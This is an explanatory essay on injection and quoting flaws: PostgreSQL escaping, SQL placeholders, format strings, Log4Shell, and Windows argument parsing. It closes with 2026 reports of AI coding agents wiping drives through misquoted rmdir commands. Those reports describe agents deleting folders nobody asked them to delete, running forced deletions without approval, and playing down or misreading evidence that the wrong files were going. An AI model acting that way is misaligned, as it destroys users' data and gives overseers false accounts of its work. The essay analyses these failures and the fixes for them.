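Programmers who escape values are usually told to use the database's own functions instead of writing theirs. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) reports a flaw in four such functions, `PQescapeLiteral`, `PQescapeIdentifier`, `PQescapeString` and `PQescapeStringConn`, all part of the library that C programs use to talk to the database. When a text contained bytes that were invalid in its encoding, the functions could leave quoting characters active. The project rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and fixed it in all five supported major versions on 13 February 2025.

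The flaw allowed SQL injection only in certain programs. PostgreSQL explains that there was no danger when a program sent the escaped text straight to the server, because the server checks the encoding itself. The danger arose when a program used the text to build input for `psql`. Before `psql` sends anything on, it parses its input to find where each statement ends, and it had never checked the encoding carefully. According to Freund, in *Fix handling of invalidly encoded data in escaping functions*, badly encoded input could make `psql` misparse the escaped string. The functions' output was safe for the server, then, but some programs had put another parser in between. (The advisory also covers a second route, through PostgreSQL's command-line utilities, which needs an unusual pair of Chinese encodings.)

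The corrected functions check that their input is valid and report an error if it isn't. Some of the older ones have no way to report errors, so they alter the output to make sure the server will reject it. The fix still works only if the function, the server and every program between them use the same encoding.

A week later the project had to fix the new code. Two of the functions ignored the length that the caller gave them and read to the end of the string, which PostgreSQL's *Release 14.17* (2025) calls "one serious oversight". A call meant to quote only the first part of a text could therefore quote all of it. Misch and Freund, in *With GB18030, prevent SIGSEGV from reading past end of allocation*, then fixed another fault, in which the same four functions could crash a program that gave them an incomplete character in a Chinese encoding.

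Few programs build `psql` input from untrusted text, so the first flaw probably put few at risk. But the people who wrote the server's parser also wrote these functions, specifically to make untrusted text safe. If these functions can mishandle invalid characters, one written for a single application is unlikely to do better. A program that sends its values as parameters never calls these functions, so the flaw did not affect it.

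### What a parameter cannot carry

A placeholder can only stand for a value, so `SELECT * FROM $1` is a syntax error. The database needs table and column names to interpret a query, so those have to be in the query text from the start, as do keywords such as `ASC` and `DESC`, which set the sort order.

`SELECT * FROM products ORDER BY $1` is worse because it runs without an error. If the program supplies `price` as the value, PostgreSQL sorts the products by the text "price" instead of by the `price` column. The text is the same for every row, so the products come back in no particular order.

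Programmers who want users to choose the sort order therefore tend to go back to pasting user input into the query. FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program, had an injection flaw in the `ORDER BY` clause of its programming interface. The flaw was published in February 2026 in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, where it is one of 28,615 records that cite SQL injection. The *Phrack* article had already described the problem in a sample file on Microsoft's web server that took the name of a new table from the visitor's request.

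The safe way is to keep the permitted names in the program. If the user chooses "cheapest first", the program adds `ORDER BY price ASC` from its own code, and nothing the user typed enters the query. This doesn't work when the program can't know the names in advance, as with a tool that has to open any database. Such a tool depends on escaping again, because it has to quote each name as an identifier. In standard SQL, this means putting the name in double quotes and doubling any double quote inside it. `PQescapeIdentifier`, one of the four faulty functions, does this quoting. A later section describes agent database tools that mishandle such names.

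Even a value that arrives intact can have a special meaning for the operation that uses it, just as a command can read a file name that begins with a dash as an option. SQL's `LIKE` operator compares text with a pattern in which `%` matches any sequence of characters. A search for `name LIKE $1` with the value `100%` finds "100% cotton" and also "1000 screws". The placeholder prevents the value from being parsed as SQL, but `LIKE` still treats the percent sign as a wildcard, so the program has to escape it separately.

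### Placeholders that only paste text

Some libraries accept a query with placeholders and a separate list of values, then escape the values and paste them into the query before sending it. The database receives one finished string with no placeholders. PHP's standard database library, PDO, does this for MySQL unless the programmer turns it off, and the Python library psycopg2 does it for PostgreSQL. This is partly for speed, because a query that runs only once then needs one message to the server instead of two.

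This is still much safer than pasting by hand. The library escapes every value, so the programmer can't forget one, and it adds quotation marks where a value's type requires them. But it can still fail because escaping depends on the connection's encoding and on whether the server treats backslashes as special. If the program changes either setting and the library doesn't detect it, the values may no longer be safe. psycopg2 quotes text with one of PostgreSQL's four escaping functions and sends the result directly to the server, which is the case in which the project found no danger.

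The library also has to find the placeholders. PDO uses a question mark, which can also appear inside a quoted value or a comment, so PDO needs a small SQL parser of its own to tell them apart, and that parser can interpret a query differently from the database's. psycopg2 doesn't parse the SQL and treats a percent sign as special wherever it appears. In a query with parameters, a programmer who wants a literal `%` therefore has to escape it as `%%`, even though parameters are meant to make escaping unnecessary.

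The same call with the same placeholders can send the values separately from the query or paste them into it, depending on the library, its version and its settings. A reader can't tell which happens from the program's code. For example, psycopg2's successor, Psycopg 3, sends them separately by default.

### Input under one node of the parse tree

Although programmers had been fighting SQL injection for years, Su and Wassermann found no formal definition of it, which meant that nobody could prove that a defence worked. Their own definition rests on the *parse tree*, which shows how a parser groups the characters of a query into values, comparisons and conditions. This is a simplified tree for the condition in the login example:

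```
condition
├── condition
│   ├── name = 'badguy'
│   ├── AND
│   └── password = ''
├── OR
└── 'a' = 'a'
```

They treat an application as a function that takes input strings i₁ to iₙ, may filter each one (by escaping it, for example), and joins the results with constant strings to make a query q. The query is an injection attack if both of these conditions hold:

- q has a valid parse tree.
- At least one of the filtered inputs in q is not a *valid syntactic form*. To be one, it must have a node of the tree to itself: everything beneath the node comes from that input, and the whole input is beneath it. The node must also be of a kind that the application's policy allows, such as a number or the contents of a text value.

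An ordinary password passes because it fills only the text value. The input `' OR 'a'='a` covers the closing quotation mark of the empty password, the `OR`, and all of the comparison `'a'='a'` except its last quotation mark. The smallest parse-tree node that contains all of this input is the whole condition, which also contains the name, so no node matches the input exactly.

The definition needs a grammar because whether an input is an attack depends on where it appears in the query. A complete SQL statement is harmless as the title of a bug report, where it sits between quotation marks, but may be an attack elsewhere. A filter that searches inputs for suspicious words or characters can't tell these cases apart, so it will block some honest users and miss some attacks. Only parsing the whole query with the grammar determines which node each character belongs to.

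Su and Wassermann built a checker, SQLCHECK, on this definition. It puts a random four-letter marker before and after each input, and the markers stay around it in the finished query. A modified SQL grammar allows the markers only around the permitted kinds of node. If the query parses under that grammar, the checker removes the markers and sends the query to the database. Otherwise it blocks the query. On five web applications, each in a PHP and a Java version, it stopped all 36,848 attacks and let through all 7,648 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. The attacks came from existing lists and were not designed to beat this checker. An attacker who guessed the markers could get past it, so Su and Wassermann propose escaping any marker that appears in the input.

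The paper applies the same definition to shell commands, so it can also classify the deletions in the previous section. If a program pastes `/Volumes/Disk 1` into a shell command without quotes, the shell splits the path into two words, and this counts as an attack even though nobody meant any harm. Bumblebee's stray space doesn't count, because it was in the constant part of the command, which the definition treats as what the programmer intended. A path of `/` doesn't count either, however much it deletes, because it is a single word. The O'Brian query also isn't an attack, because it has no valid parse tree and the database rejects it.

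A prepared statement satisfies the definition without any check, because each value fills a place that the parser has already marked as a value. This is too strict for some applications. The bug tracker Bugzilla, for example, lets users save whole search conditions and run them later, but a placeholder can't hold a condition. SQLCHECK can allow such conditions if that kind of node is added to its policy.

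But SQLCHECK uses its own copy of the SQL grammar. If the database parses some construct differently, the tree SQLCHECK checks is not the tree the database runs, and the check can fail for the same reason an escaping function can. Su and Wassermann considered building the check into the database's parser, which would have removed this risk, but decided against it because programmers often move applications between databases and could lose the protection without realising it.

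## Format strings treated as instructions

The percent sign that psycopg2 treats as special comes from C, where the standard printing function, `printf`, takes a template called the *format string* as its first argument. A percent sign in the format string begins a *directive*: `%d` stands for a whole number, `%s` for a piece of text and `%%` for a literal percent sign.

```
printf("%s has %d commits", name, count);
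```

`printf` reads the template from left to right and copies ordinary characters to the output. At each directive it takes the next argument and prints that instead. With the name `ana` and the count 12, the output is `ana has 12 commits`.

### A text in the template's place

A programmer who only wants to print a text can write either of these:

```
printf("%s", text);
printf(text);
```

In the first line the template is `%s`, and `printf` copies the text without looking for directives inside it. In the second line the text itself is the template. The two give the same output until the text contains a percent sign:

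| Text | `printf("%s", text)` | `printf(text)` |
|---|---|---|
| `Half done` | `Half done` | `Half done` |
| `100% done` | `100% done` | `100 4210one`, or some other number |
| `100%% done` | `100%% done` | `100% done` |

In the second row, `printf` interprets `% d` as a directive to print a number, with a space in front if it isn't negative. The caller supplied no number, but in C a function like `printf` can't check how many arguments it received, so `printf` prints whatever is in the next argument's place. With `%s`, it treats that value as the address of some text, and the program will probably crash.

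`%n` prints nothing. It stores the number of characters printed so far at an address given by the next argument. *Format String Attacks* (Newsham, 2000) lists it among the little-known features of `printf` and shows a legitimate use, finding the column where the second of two numbers begins. If the caller supplied no address, `printf` takes some other value from memory, treats it as an address and writes the count there. Someone who can choose the format string may be able to control what the program does next.

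An SQL value has to get out of its quotation marks before it can do harm, but with a format string the programmer has already put the text where the instructions go. Doubling every percent sign would make the text safe, as the last row of the table suggests, but adding `"%s"` as the format string is easier and works like a placeholder in a query.

### The wu-ftpd flaw

Tymm Twillman found a bug of this kind in a file server called ProFTPD in September 1999, but few people noticed until the following summer. In July 2000 CERT/CC (2000), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security problems, issued an advisory about wu-ftpd, another widely used file server. Several function calls behind its "site exec" command, which lets users run a few permitted programs on the server, lacked a format argument. A remote user could therefore run any code as root, the account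 with full control of the machine, and needed only an anonymous login if "site exec" was on. The flaw had apparently been there since version 2.0 in 1993, and attackers were already using it.

Shankar, Talwar and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities with Type Qualifiers*, trace the bug to a call that looks harmless:

```
lreply(200, buf);
```

Here `buf` holds a line of text from the network. The second parameter of `lreply` is a format string, which the function passes to `vsnprintf`, a variant of `printf`. The programmer should have written `lreply(200, "%s", buf)`.

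Newsham blamed such bugs on lazy programmers who save six bytes by leaving out the `"%s"`. That seems harsh in this case, because nothing in the name `lreply` suggests that it takes a template, and the call to `vsnprintf` was in a different file. Searching the source for `printf(text)` would have missed the bug for the same reason. Testing often misses these bugs too, because many are in code that reports rare errors.

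CERT/CC described a second flaw in the same advisory, in calls to `setproctitle`, which sets a running program's description in the system's process list. This function also takes a template, but programmers had passed it plain text instead in several file servers, including OpenBSD's. MIT's Kerberos file server had its own `setproctitle`, which took no template, so the same kind of call was harmless there.

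### Why these bugs became rarer

In October 2002, format string flaws were the eighth most common type in MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE (2002), with 102 entries. The category that combined shell metacharacters and SQL injection had 155. SQL injection alone ranked second in both 2005 and 2006, according to MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*. It is still second in MITRE's 2025 list, which doesn't include format strings.

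These rankings count reported bugs, so they partly depend on where people look. MITRE suspected that researchers paid little attention to format string bugs outside C, because those bugs rarely let an attacker run code. The growth of web programming in other languages therefore probably accounts for some of the change.

But format string bugs are unusually easy to prevent, because the programmer nearly always knows the template when writing the program, and only the values change from one run to the next. A compiler can therefore warn about any template that isn't constant, without tracing where the data comes from or recognizing an attack. *Warning Options*, from the manual for version 3.1 of the GNU compiler (GCC), describes two such warnings. `-Wformat-nonliteral` covers any template that isn't written out in the source. `-Wformat-security` covers only those with no further arguments,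 as in `printf(foo)`. A programmer can also declare that a function such as `lreply` takes a template, and GCC then checks calls to it in the same way.

Warnings only help if people turn them on and act on them. Intel (2024) still leaves the security warning off by default in its compiler. Mandriva, a Linux distribution, made it an error, so programs with such a call wouldn't compile. In a bug report to the makers of the spreadsheet Gnumeric, Wang (2008) explained that under Mandriva's settings `g_warning(msg)` had to become `g_warning("%s", msg)`. The change is safe even if `msg` could never have contained a percent sign, so nobody needs to work out whether each case is a real bug.

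A similar rule for SQL would reject a lot of correct code, because programs often assemble a query from parts, for instance when a search form has optional fields. An ordinary C compiler treats the result like any other string.

### Tracing text to a template

Shankar and colleagues built a more precise check, which allows a variable as a template as long as no outsider can influence it. Their tool, `cqual`, gives C types one of two extra labels. Data that an attacker might control is *tainted*, and everything else is *untainted*. A function that accepts tainted data can also accept untainted data, but not the reverse. If ≤ means "can be used as", the rule is:

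untainted ≤ tainted

The user labels a few inputs and library functions, and the tool infers the other labels from the code. Take this fragment, where `getenv` reads a setting from outside the program:

```
s = getenv("LD_LIBRARY_PATH");
t = s;
printf(t);
```

The result of `getenv` is tainted, and `printf` requires an untainted template. The assignments give the text in `s` and `t` the same label as the result of `getenv`, so the tool arrives at this chain:

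tainted = label(s) = label(t) ≤ label(template) = untainted

That would require tainted ≤ untainted, which the rule forbids, so the tool issues a warning. It can follow text through a wrapper such as `lreply` in the same way, without running the program.

Shankar and colleagues tried the tool on ten C programs of up to 43,000 lines. Three programs had one real bug each, and the tool found all three while giving 19 warnings. One bug can cause several warnings. The other seven programs produced no warnings once the researchers had labelled some extra functions by hand. Two of those seven contained calls that human reviewers had found suspicious but couldn't settle, and the tool's analysis indicated that they were safe. The slowest analysis took just over six minutes, but preparing each program took half an hour to an hour.

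Other people already knew about all three bugs, so the trial is better evidence that the tool catches typical cases than that it finds what reviewers miss. The tool also can't follow text through every conversion between C types. A programmer who has checked some input can relabel it as untainted, and the tool accepts the new label but can't verify the check.

Another defence works while the program runs. Shankar and colleagues describe `libformat`, a library that stops a program if a template contains `%n` and is in writable memory. Constant templates are normally in read-only memory, so this is a rough test of whether the programmer wrote the template. Mandriva's settings turned on a similar check in the GNU C library. Anyone who can supply the template can still stop the program, but that is much less serious than taking it over.

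Templates that can't be constant remain a problem. CVE Find's *CWE-134 Detail* (2006), a copy of MITRE's entry for this type of flaw, mentions translation as one source. Word order differs between languages, so translators need to change the whole template, which programs often load from a separate file. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives a 2026 example from the text editor Notepad++. Before version 8.9.4, a harmful language pack could supply a template that made the editor crash or reveal parts of its memory when the user ran a search. A program can guard against this by checking that the translated template has the same directives as the original.

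### Log4Shell

In December 2021 the same fault appeared in Log4j, a Java library that many programs use to write their logs. Goers (2021) announced for the Apache project, in *CVE-2021-44228*, that anyone who controlled part of a log message could make the program run code from a server of their choice. Apache rated the severity of the flaw, which soon became known as Log4Shell, 10.0 out of 10.

Log4j has a small language of *lookups*, which are expressions between `${` and `}`. For example, it replaces `${java:version}` with the version of Java in use. This is useful in a configuration file, but Log4j also evaluated lookups in the messages it was logging:

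1. A program calls `logger.error("No such user: {}", name)`.
2. Log4j puts the name in place of the `{}`.
3. Log4j searches the finished message for lookups.
4. It evaluates any that it finds and writes the result to the log.

A visitor who entered `${java:version}` as a name would therefore have put the Java version in the log. That is harmless, but another kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface for fetching objects by name, sometimes from another computer. Apache's *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, the original feature request, proposed using it "in the configuration" so that each web application could have its own log file. Log4j added it in version 2.0-beta9, the first version with the flaw. Because Log4j also performed lookups on messages, a name typed into a login form could now make the program fetch an object from a stranger's server.

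The programmer in this example followed the practice C programmers learned after wu-ftpd, keeping the template constant and passing the name as a separate argument. This is enough for `printf`, which parses the template only once and never looks for directives in the text it inserts. Log4j parsed the message again after inserting the name, when nothing marked which characters had come from the visitor. A constant template protects a value only if no later step parses the result, much as an argument array protects an argument only until it reaches the next program.

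Removing the extra parse took several attempts. Goers's notice recommended a setting that switched message lookups off in many of the older versions. Apache later withdrew this advice because some parts of the library could still evaluate them, including a call that looks just like the C remedy, `Logger.printf("%s", userInput)`. The new versions went further each time:

| Version | What Apache changed |
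|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Turned message lookups off by default |
| 2.16.0 | Removed message lookups and turned JNDI off by default |
| 2.17.0 | Stopped evaluating lookups nested inside other lookups, except in the configuration |

Log4j 2.15.0 was still vulnerable if its configuration used a lookup to insert a visitor's data, such as a login name, into each log line, because Log4j then evaluated any lookup in that data. Apache first rated this second flaw's severity at 3.7, then raised it to 9.0 after researchers found ways to run code with it. In 2.16.0, a lookup that referred to itself could still crash the program, which 2.17.0 fixed.

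Hardly anyone seems to have wanted message lookups. In *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, the ticket behind the change in Log4j 2.15.0, Kozak reported finding no use of them on GitHub or Stack Overflow. Log4j still took time to search every message for them. Its developers knew about the feature, since a way to turn it off had existed from version 2.7. But a programmer who only wanted a line in a log file had little reason to suspect that Log4j would parse the line for instructions.

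`%n` was a similar danger in C, and so is history expansion in an interactive shell, which a later section covers. In each case, users thought they were handling plain text, but the program interpreted it as instructions in a small language. If nobody needs that language there, switching it off protects every caller, including those who have never heard of it. `printf` would be of little use without its directives, so C programmers had to use templates written in advance instead.

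Log4j no longer supports message lookups, and Apache's *Security* says format strings "should be compile-time constants" and must never include a user's input. It also warns that Log4j's plain-text layout doesn't escape line breaks by default. A name with a line break in it can therefore still add a fake entry that a person or program reading the log can't tell from a real one. For logs that contain users' input, Apache recommends a structured format such as JSON, which escapes the line break.

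## Coding agents that deleted whole Windows drives

In 2026, users of several AI coding agents reported losing most of a drive when the agent only needed to delete one folder. At least some of these losses happened because Windows programs differ in how they read quotation marks. Windows gives a program its arguments as one string, which the program has to split, so nearly every program's arguments are parsed a second time. Log4j similarly parsed each message a second time after inserting a visitor's text.

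### Three sets of quoting rules

Most Windows programs leave the splitting to the C runtime, a standard library for programs written in C, according to Microsoft's *Why does the runas command require its command line to be quoted?* (2011). The two shells that come with Windows, `cmd.exe` and the newer PowerShell, each have rules of their own. The three parsers disagree about a backslash followed by a quotation mark:

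| Parser | Escape character | `\"` inside a quoted string |
|---|---|---|
| C runtime | backslash | a literal quotation mark |
| `cmd.exe` | caret | a backslash, then the end of the string |
| PowerShell | backtick | a backslash, then the end of the string |

Microsoft's *Parsing C Command-Line Arguments* documents the C runtime's rule that `\"` means a literal double quote, as it does in JSON and Bash. Someone used to those languages will probably write `\"` in a Windows shell too.

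One command can pass through several of these parsers, as in the earlier example where PowerShell lost the quotation marks in a commit message while passing it on. Since version 7.3, according to Microsoft's *about_Parsing*, PowerShell has preserved these marks for most programs, but it still uses the old method for `cmd.exe`. An earlier preview version used the new method for `cmd.exe` too, but this put a backslash before each inner quotation mark and broke commands meant for `cmd.exe`, as a user showed in *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes*.

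`cmd.exe` has another rule for `/c`, the option that makes it run one command and exit. It keeps the quotation marks around the command only if all five conditions listed in Microsoft's *cmd* hold, including that the quoted text is the name of an executable file. Otherwise, if the command starts with a quotation mark, `cmd.exe` removes that mark and the last one.

### An argument array that starts a shell

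Most programming languages let a Windows program pass arguments to another program as an array, as on Unix. But the language's library then has to turn the array into one string, and it normally escapes each argument for the C runtime. *BatBadBut* (RyotaK, 2024) showed that this escaping can fail for batch files, which are scripts for `cmd.exe`.

Windows can't run a batch file directly, so it starts `cmd.exe`, even if the programmer chose not to use a shell. The library that launches the batch file puts a backslash before any quotation mark in an argument, but `cmd.exe` still treats that mark as the end of the string and may run part of the argument as a command. Better escaping is hard to write because `cmd.exe` expands variables before any other parsing, so a variable's value can add a quotation mark after the library has done its escaping.

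Rust's documentation had promised that arguments would reach the program unchanged, without a shell evaluating them. Albini (2024) reported in *CVE-2024-24576* that Rust's security team had found no way to escape arguments for `cmd.exe` correctly in all cases, so Rust's function for starting programs now returns an error if it can't escape an argument safely. The first version of this fix looked for file names ending in `.bat` or `.cmd`. But Windows ignores trailing spaces and full stops in file names, so a batch file with an extra full stop at the end of its name got past the check. Five months later, the Rust Security Response WG announced a second fix in *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024).

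The developers of Haskell, Node.js and PHP also released patches. Those of Erlang, Go, Python and Ruby changed their documentation, while Java's declined to fix the flaw. RyotaK stressed that most applications aren't affected, and chose the name because the flaw was "about batch files and bad, but not the worst". Still, a Windows programmer can't tell from an argument array alone whether the arguments are safe, because the call may involve a shell that doesn't appear in it, as with `ssh`.

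### The deletion of 15 June 2026

The best-documented case involves Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user had set it to run commands automatically and asked it to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. The move worked. The agent then issued a command to delete the old folder, which was now empty and which the user hadn't asked it to delete. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user published the command from Cursor's stored records. Its first part, with the user's name left out of the path, was:

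```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\"" 2>&1
```

`rmdir`, also called `rd`, deletes a folder. `/s` makes it delete everything inside as well, and `/q` stops it from asking for confirmation. The agent had labelled the command "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". A second command on the same line checked whether the folder was gone.

The user lost about 200 GB, including most of the installed programs, and had to reinstall Windows. (The report describes this as free space falling from about 400 GB to 200 GB, but deleting files increases free space, so the figures presumably refer to space in use.)

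Deleting an empty folder should have produced no output. Instead, the result returned to the agent contained about 95 KB of lines like this one, which ends with the Chinese for "access denied":

```
\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\share\cmake-3.31\Modules\Compiler\XL-C.cmake - 拒绝访问。
```

`PROGRA~1` is Windows' short name for the `Program Files` folder. `rmdir` was evidently working through the whole drive, deleting what it could and printing a line for each file it couldn't. In its next internal note, the agent wrote that a quotation mark problem had made `rmdir` delete the root of C: by mistake, and that the move had succeeded.

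One step earlier, the agent had deleted a single file with Cursor's own delete tool, and the records show that the user approved this. They contain no user decision on the `rmdir` command. Cursor keeps a list of files that its AI has deleted, but the list omits deletions made through a shell, such as those by `rmdir`.

The user had backed up Cursor's data before reinstalling Windows and later searched it with another language model's help. The command and its output are stronger evidence than an agent's later explanation, which is all that some of the other reports include.

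### Which character was to blame

The June user thought that `cmd.exe` had stripped the outer quotation marks and so reduced the path to `C:\`. Another Cursor user lost most of the D: drive on 28 July to a command of the same form. In *Agent Shell*, that user blamed a backslash at the end of the folder's path, but in both commands the backslash after the path is part of the `\"` that was meant to close the inner quotation.

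Microsoft's documentation points to the first `\"` instead. If PowerShell read the June command, as the semicolon before its second part suggests, the steps would have been:

1. PowerShell treats the backslash as an ordinary character, so the next quotation mark ends the string. The first argument after `/c` is `rmdir /s /q \`.
2. The folder's path is now outside the quotation marks and becomes a separate argument. The two marks at the end of the path enclose nothing, so they disappear.
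3. PowerShell joins the arguments and puts quotation marks around the one that contains spaces. The result is `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \" c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\`.
4. `cmd.exe` removes the two quotation marks and runs `rmdir /s /q \ c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\`.
5. `rmdir` starts with the first path, which is a single backslash.

According to Microsoft's documentation of `rd`, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the root directory, whatever the current directory is. A backslash alone therefore refers to the root of the current drive.

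Microsoft documents how PowerShell treats a backslash, that it joins the arguments, and when `cmd.exe` removes quotation marks. The rest of this explanation is inference. These documents don't cover where PowerShell ends the first argument or the quotation marks it adds in step 3. The documented syntax of `rd` has only one path, but this explanation requires `rd` to accept two. Neither user published the string that `cmd.exe` received.

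The output supports the explanation, though. The June error lines start with a backslash and no drive letter, which fits a target of `\` better than `C:\`. The July lines do too, with paths such as `\CursorData` and `\System Volume Information`. In July the shell was working in a folder on D:, so a lone backslash would have meant the root of D:, the drive the user lost.

The July user also suspected that the deletion had spread because the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. According to Microsoft, `rmdir` can't delete the current directory. That explains why the temporary folder survived, but not why the deletion spread to the rest of the drive.

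If this reconstruction is right, replacing the two inner backslashes with backticks would have saved both drives. PowerShell would have kept the inner quotation marks in the argument and passed them to `cmd.exe` without backslashes, as `cmd.exe` requires.

It also means that these may not be changed calls in Yang and colleagues' sense. That depends on whether the tool description given to the model specified that PowerShell would parse the command. The June user published the command but not the description, so nobody outside Cursor can tell from the report.

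### Other reports from Cursor users

The other cases also come from users' posts, and most contain less evidence. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes how a user gave Cursor's agent the one-word prompt "sync" on a production server on 13 May. The agent had a permission problem with a folder and used `rd` with the same nested quotation marks. The user, who was running Cursor as an administrator, lost about 250 GB from the C: drive, including websites and encryption keys.

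In several cases the agent turned to `cmd.exe` only after an ordinary deletion had failed:

- In July, a leftover build folder kept stopping an agent from rebuilding a program. The user put the loss first at 128 GB and then at 178 GB in *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*.
- An agent couldn't delete a program that was still running, and its next attempt removed about 80 GB from D:. The user had posted *Agent wiped D* by early September.
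- According to *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, an agent first tried `Remove-Item`, PowerShell's own delete command. When that can fail because a file is in use, the agent falls back on `cmd.exe`, and this user lost most of their personal folders.

Windows often refuses to delete files that a program is using, so agents will run into this problem regularly. Switching to `cmd.exe` doesn't release the files, and it adds another parser. The path in the last case contained spaces, so the shell may have cut it at a space instead of reducing it to a backslash.

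The agents also misread signs that their commands were reaching the wrong folders. In the May case, according to the user, the agent saw deletions under `\inetpub\`, the web server's folder, but played them down in its reasoning and carried on. In the July case on D:, Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. The agent concluded that the cleanup had failed because `rmdir` returned an error code and the temporary folder still existed, although the error lines named folders elsewhere on the drive.

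These incidents don't show how often such commands go wrong, because people don't post about deletions that work as intended. A later section covers measured rates of changed calls on Windows.

### OpenAI's and Google's agents

The same quoting error appeared with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In February 2026 a user asked it for a PowerShell script to remove folders of cached Python files, and the script deleted the contents of the F: drive. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) summarises the user's Reddit post. It traces the deletion to the script's use of backslashes to escape quotation marks when PowerShell called `cmd.exe`, which cut the path down to a single backslash. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* adds that PowerShell needed a backtick instead of a backslash.

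Another Codex user published this command in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

The command ran for about 14 seconds and emptied almost the whole project folder on the E: drive. The user guessed that the folder's name had been lost and that `rmdir` had defaulted to the current folder. A lone backslash seems more likely, since the command has the same form as Cursor's, but then files elsewhere on E: should have disappeared too, and the user mentions only the project. Codex may have been running in a *sandbox*, which restricts the files a command can change. If the sandbox allowed changes only inside the project, a command to delete the whole drive would have deleted only the project's files.

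Users reported larger losses of 370 GB, 700 GB and 240 GB in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread from March 2026. Many had turned on Full Access, a mode without a sandbox or approval prompts. One said they did so because Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. The thread doesn't show any of the destructive commands, so these cases are weak evidence about quoting.

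Some deletions clearly had another cause. In July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, said that OpenAI had investigated reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files. He said the model most often tried to point the variable `HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is closer to Steam's empty variable than to a quoting error.

Google's agent Antigravity wiped a user's C: drive on 21 July, according to *CRITICAL BUG*. The user had told it to stop a download, delete that session's working folders and start again. The agent later reported its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which matches the explanation above. However, models can be wrong about their own earlier actions, and the agent's report left out the command as originally written, before the shells processed it. The user recovered most of the files from cloud copies. In *Antigravity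 Delete My C*, another user reported losing a C: drive twice but gave no cause.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's staff answered the March thread by asking for logs and escalating the reports. On 19 March, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026) added safety rules to the descriptions of Codex's shell tools. The model must not build a destructive command in one shell and pass it to another. It should use PowerShell's own commands with the option `-LiteralPath`, and check before any recursive deletion that the full path is inside the intended folder. These rules address the cause directly, but they are instructions to a model, and the change does not block commands that break them. The descriptions also specify that the model is writing for PowerShell, so a misplaced `\"` would count as the model's error under them.

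OpenAI's Windows sandbox does limit what a faulty command can delete. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how Codex runs commands under a separate Windows account with restricted permissions. By default, these commands and any programs they start can change files only in the project folder. A misquoted `rmdir` could therefore delete everything in the project but not the rest of the drive. Before OpenAI built the sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or turn on Full Access, which remains available and bypasses the sandbox.

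Cursor's staff told the June user that this was a known problem on Windows and gave no date for a fix. In another thread, Cursor blamed the problem on differences in how PowerShell and `cmd.exe` interpret quotation marks and backslashes, and on the lack of a file sandbox on Windows. Cursor has a file sandbox on macOS and Linux. On Windows, its sandbox only filters network traffic, as a staff member confirmed in *Agent Shell fails in Agents Window but succeeds in IDE mode*.

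The advice about settings was inconsistent. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, staff recommended File-Deletion Protection and External-File Protection, while acknowledging that they didn't yet cover every quoting variant. But the June user learned that File-Deletion Protection mainly catches the Unix command `rm`, and according to another reply, in *Critical incident*, External-File Protection doesn't apply to terminal commands.

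It is also unclear whether Cursor has fixed the bug. Staff told one user, in *The cursor completely formatted my C drive*, that it "was fixed in later versions". But the reports continued, and in the thread about the loss of 80 GB from the D: drive, the company still called it a bug it was tracking.

The closest thing to a fix is in the changelog of Cursor's command-line version. By mid-November 2026, Cursor had changed Auto-review, a mode in which software decides which commands need the user's approval. It now asks before a recursive or forced deletion "whose target could resolve differently than written". The changelog's examples are an unset variable and a stray space, the kinds of fault behind the Steam and Bumblebee deletions. The description would also cover a misquoted path, but the changelog doesn't mention Windows quoting, and an approval prompt doesn't correct the command. The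 change addresses a real gap, since the user who lost 178 GB in July had Auto-review on and the command ran without an approval prompt.

The replies to the July report about Google's agent came from other users, some of whom blamed the report's author for letting commands run automatically. A sandbox was not a ready alternative, because Antigravity users on Windows had been getting an error that sandboxing wasn't supported there, as one reported in *Error executing cascade step*.

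### Asking before a deletion

Cursor's most frequent advice was to turn on "Ask Every Time", which requires approval for each shell command. A reader of the June thread objected that most commands are harmless, so people soon approve them all out of habit. Cursor's staff agreed that this *alert fatigue* was a problem. The Antigravity user also said that after hours of successful downloads, approving the next command had become automatic.

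The reader proposed asking for confirmation only before recursive or forced deletions, such as `rmdir /s /q` and `rm -rf`. Cursor's staff liked the idea, especially for deletions whose target turned out to be a drive root, a home folder or anything above the project. Prompts would then be rare enough for people to read them.

But reading the June command carefully would not have helped most people, because it names the correct folder. Cursor conceded this in the thread about the June loss on the D: drive, where a reader pointed out that nobody works through `cmd.exe`'s parsing rules in their head. To help, a prompt would have to show the path that `rmdir` will receive, and software can determine that path only by parsing the command as both shells would. Su and Wassermann's SQL checker had the same difficulty, because it relied on its own copy of the database's grammar.

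The user who lost D: in July wrote a filter that checks each command before Cursor runs it. It blocks deletions of a drive root or the shell's current folder, blocks paths with a backslash before the closing quotation mark, and asks about all other deletions. The backslash check would have caught the July command, even though the user had misidentified which backslash did the damage, but the drive-root check would have missed it. The command's target became a drive root only after the shells parsed the text.

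## QuoteBench: the same command sent through one more parser

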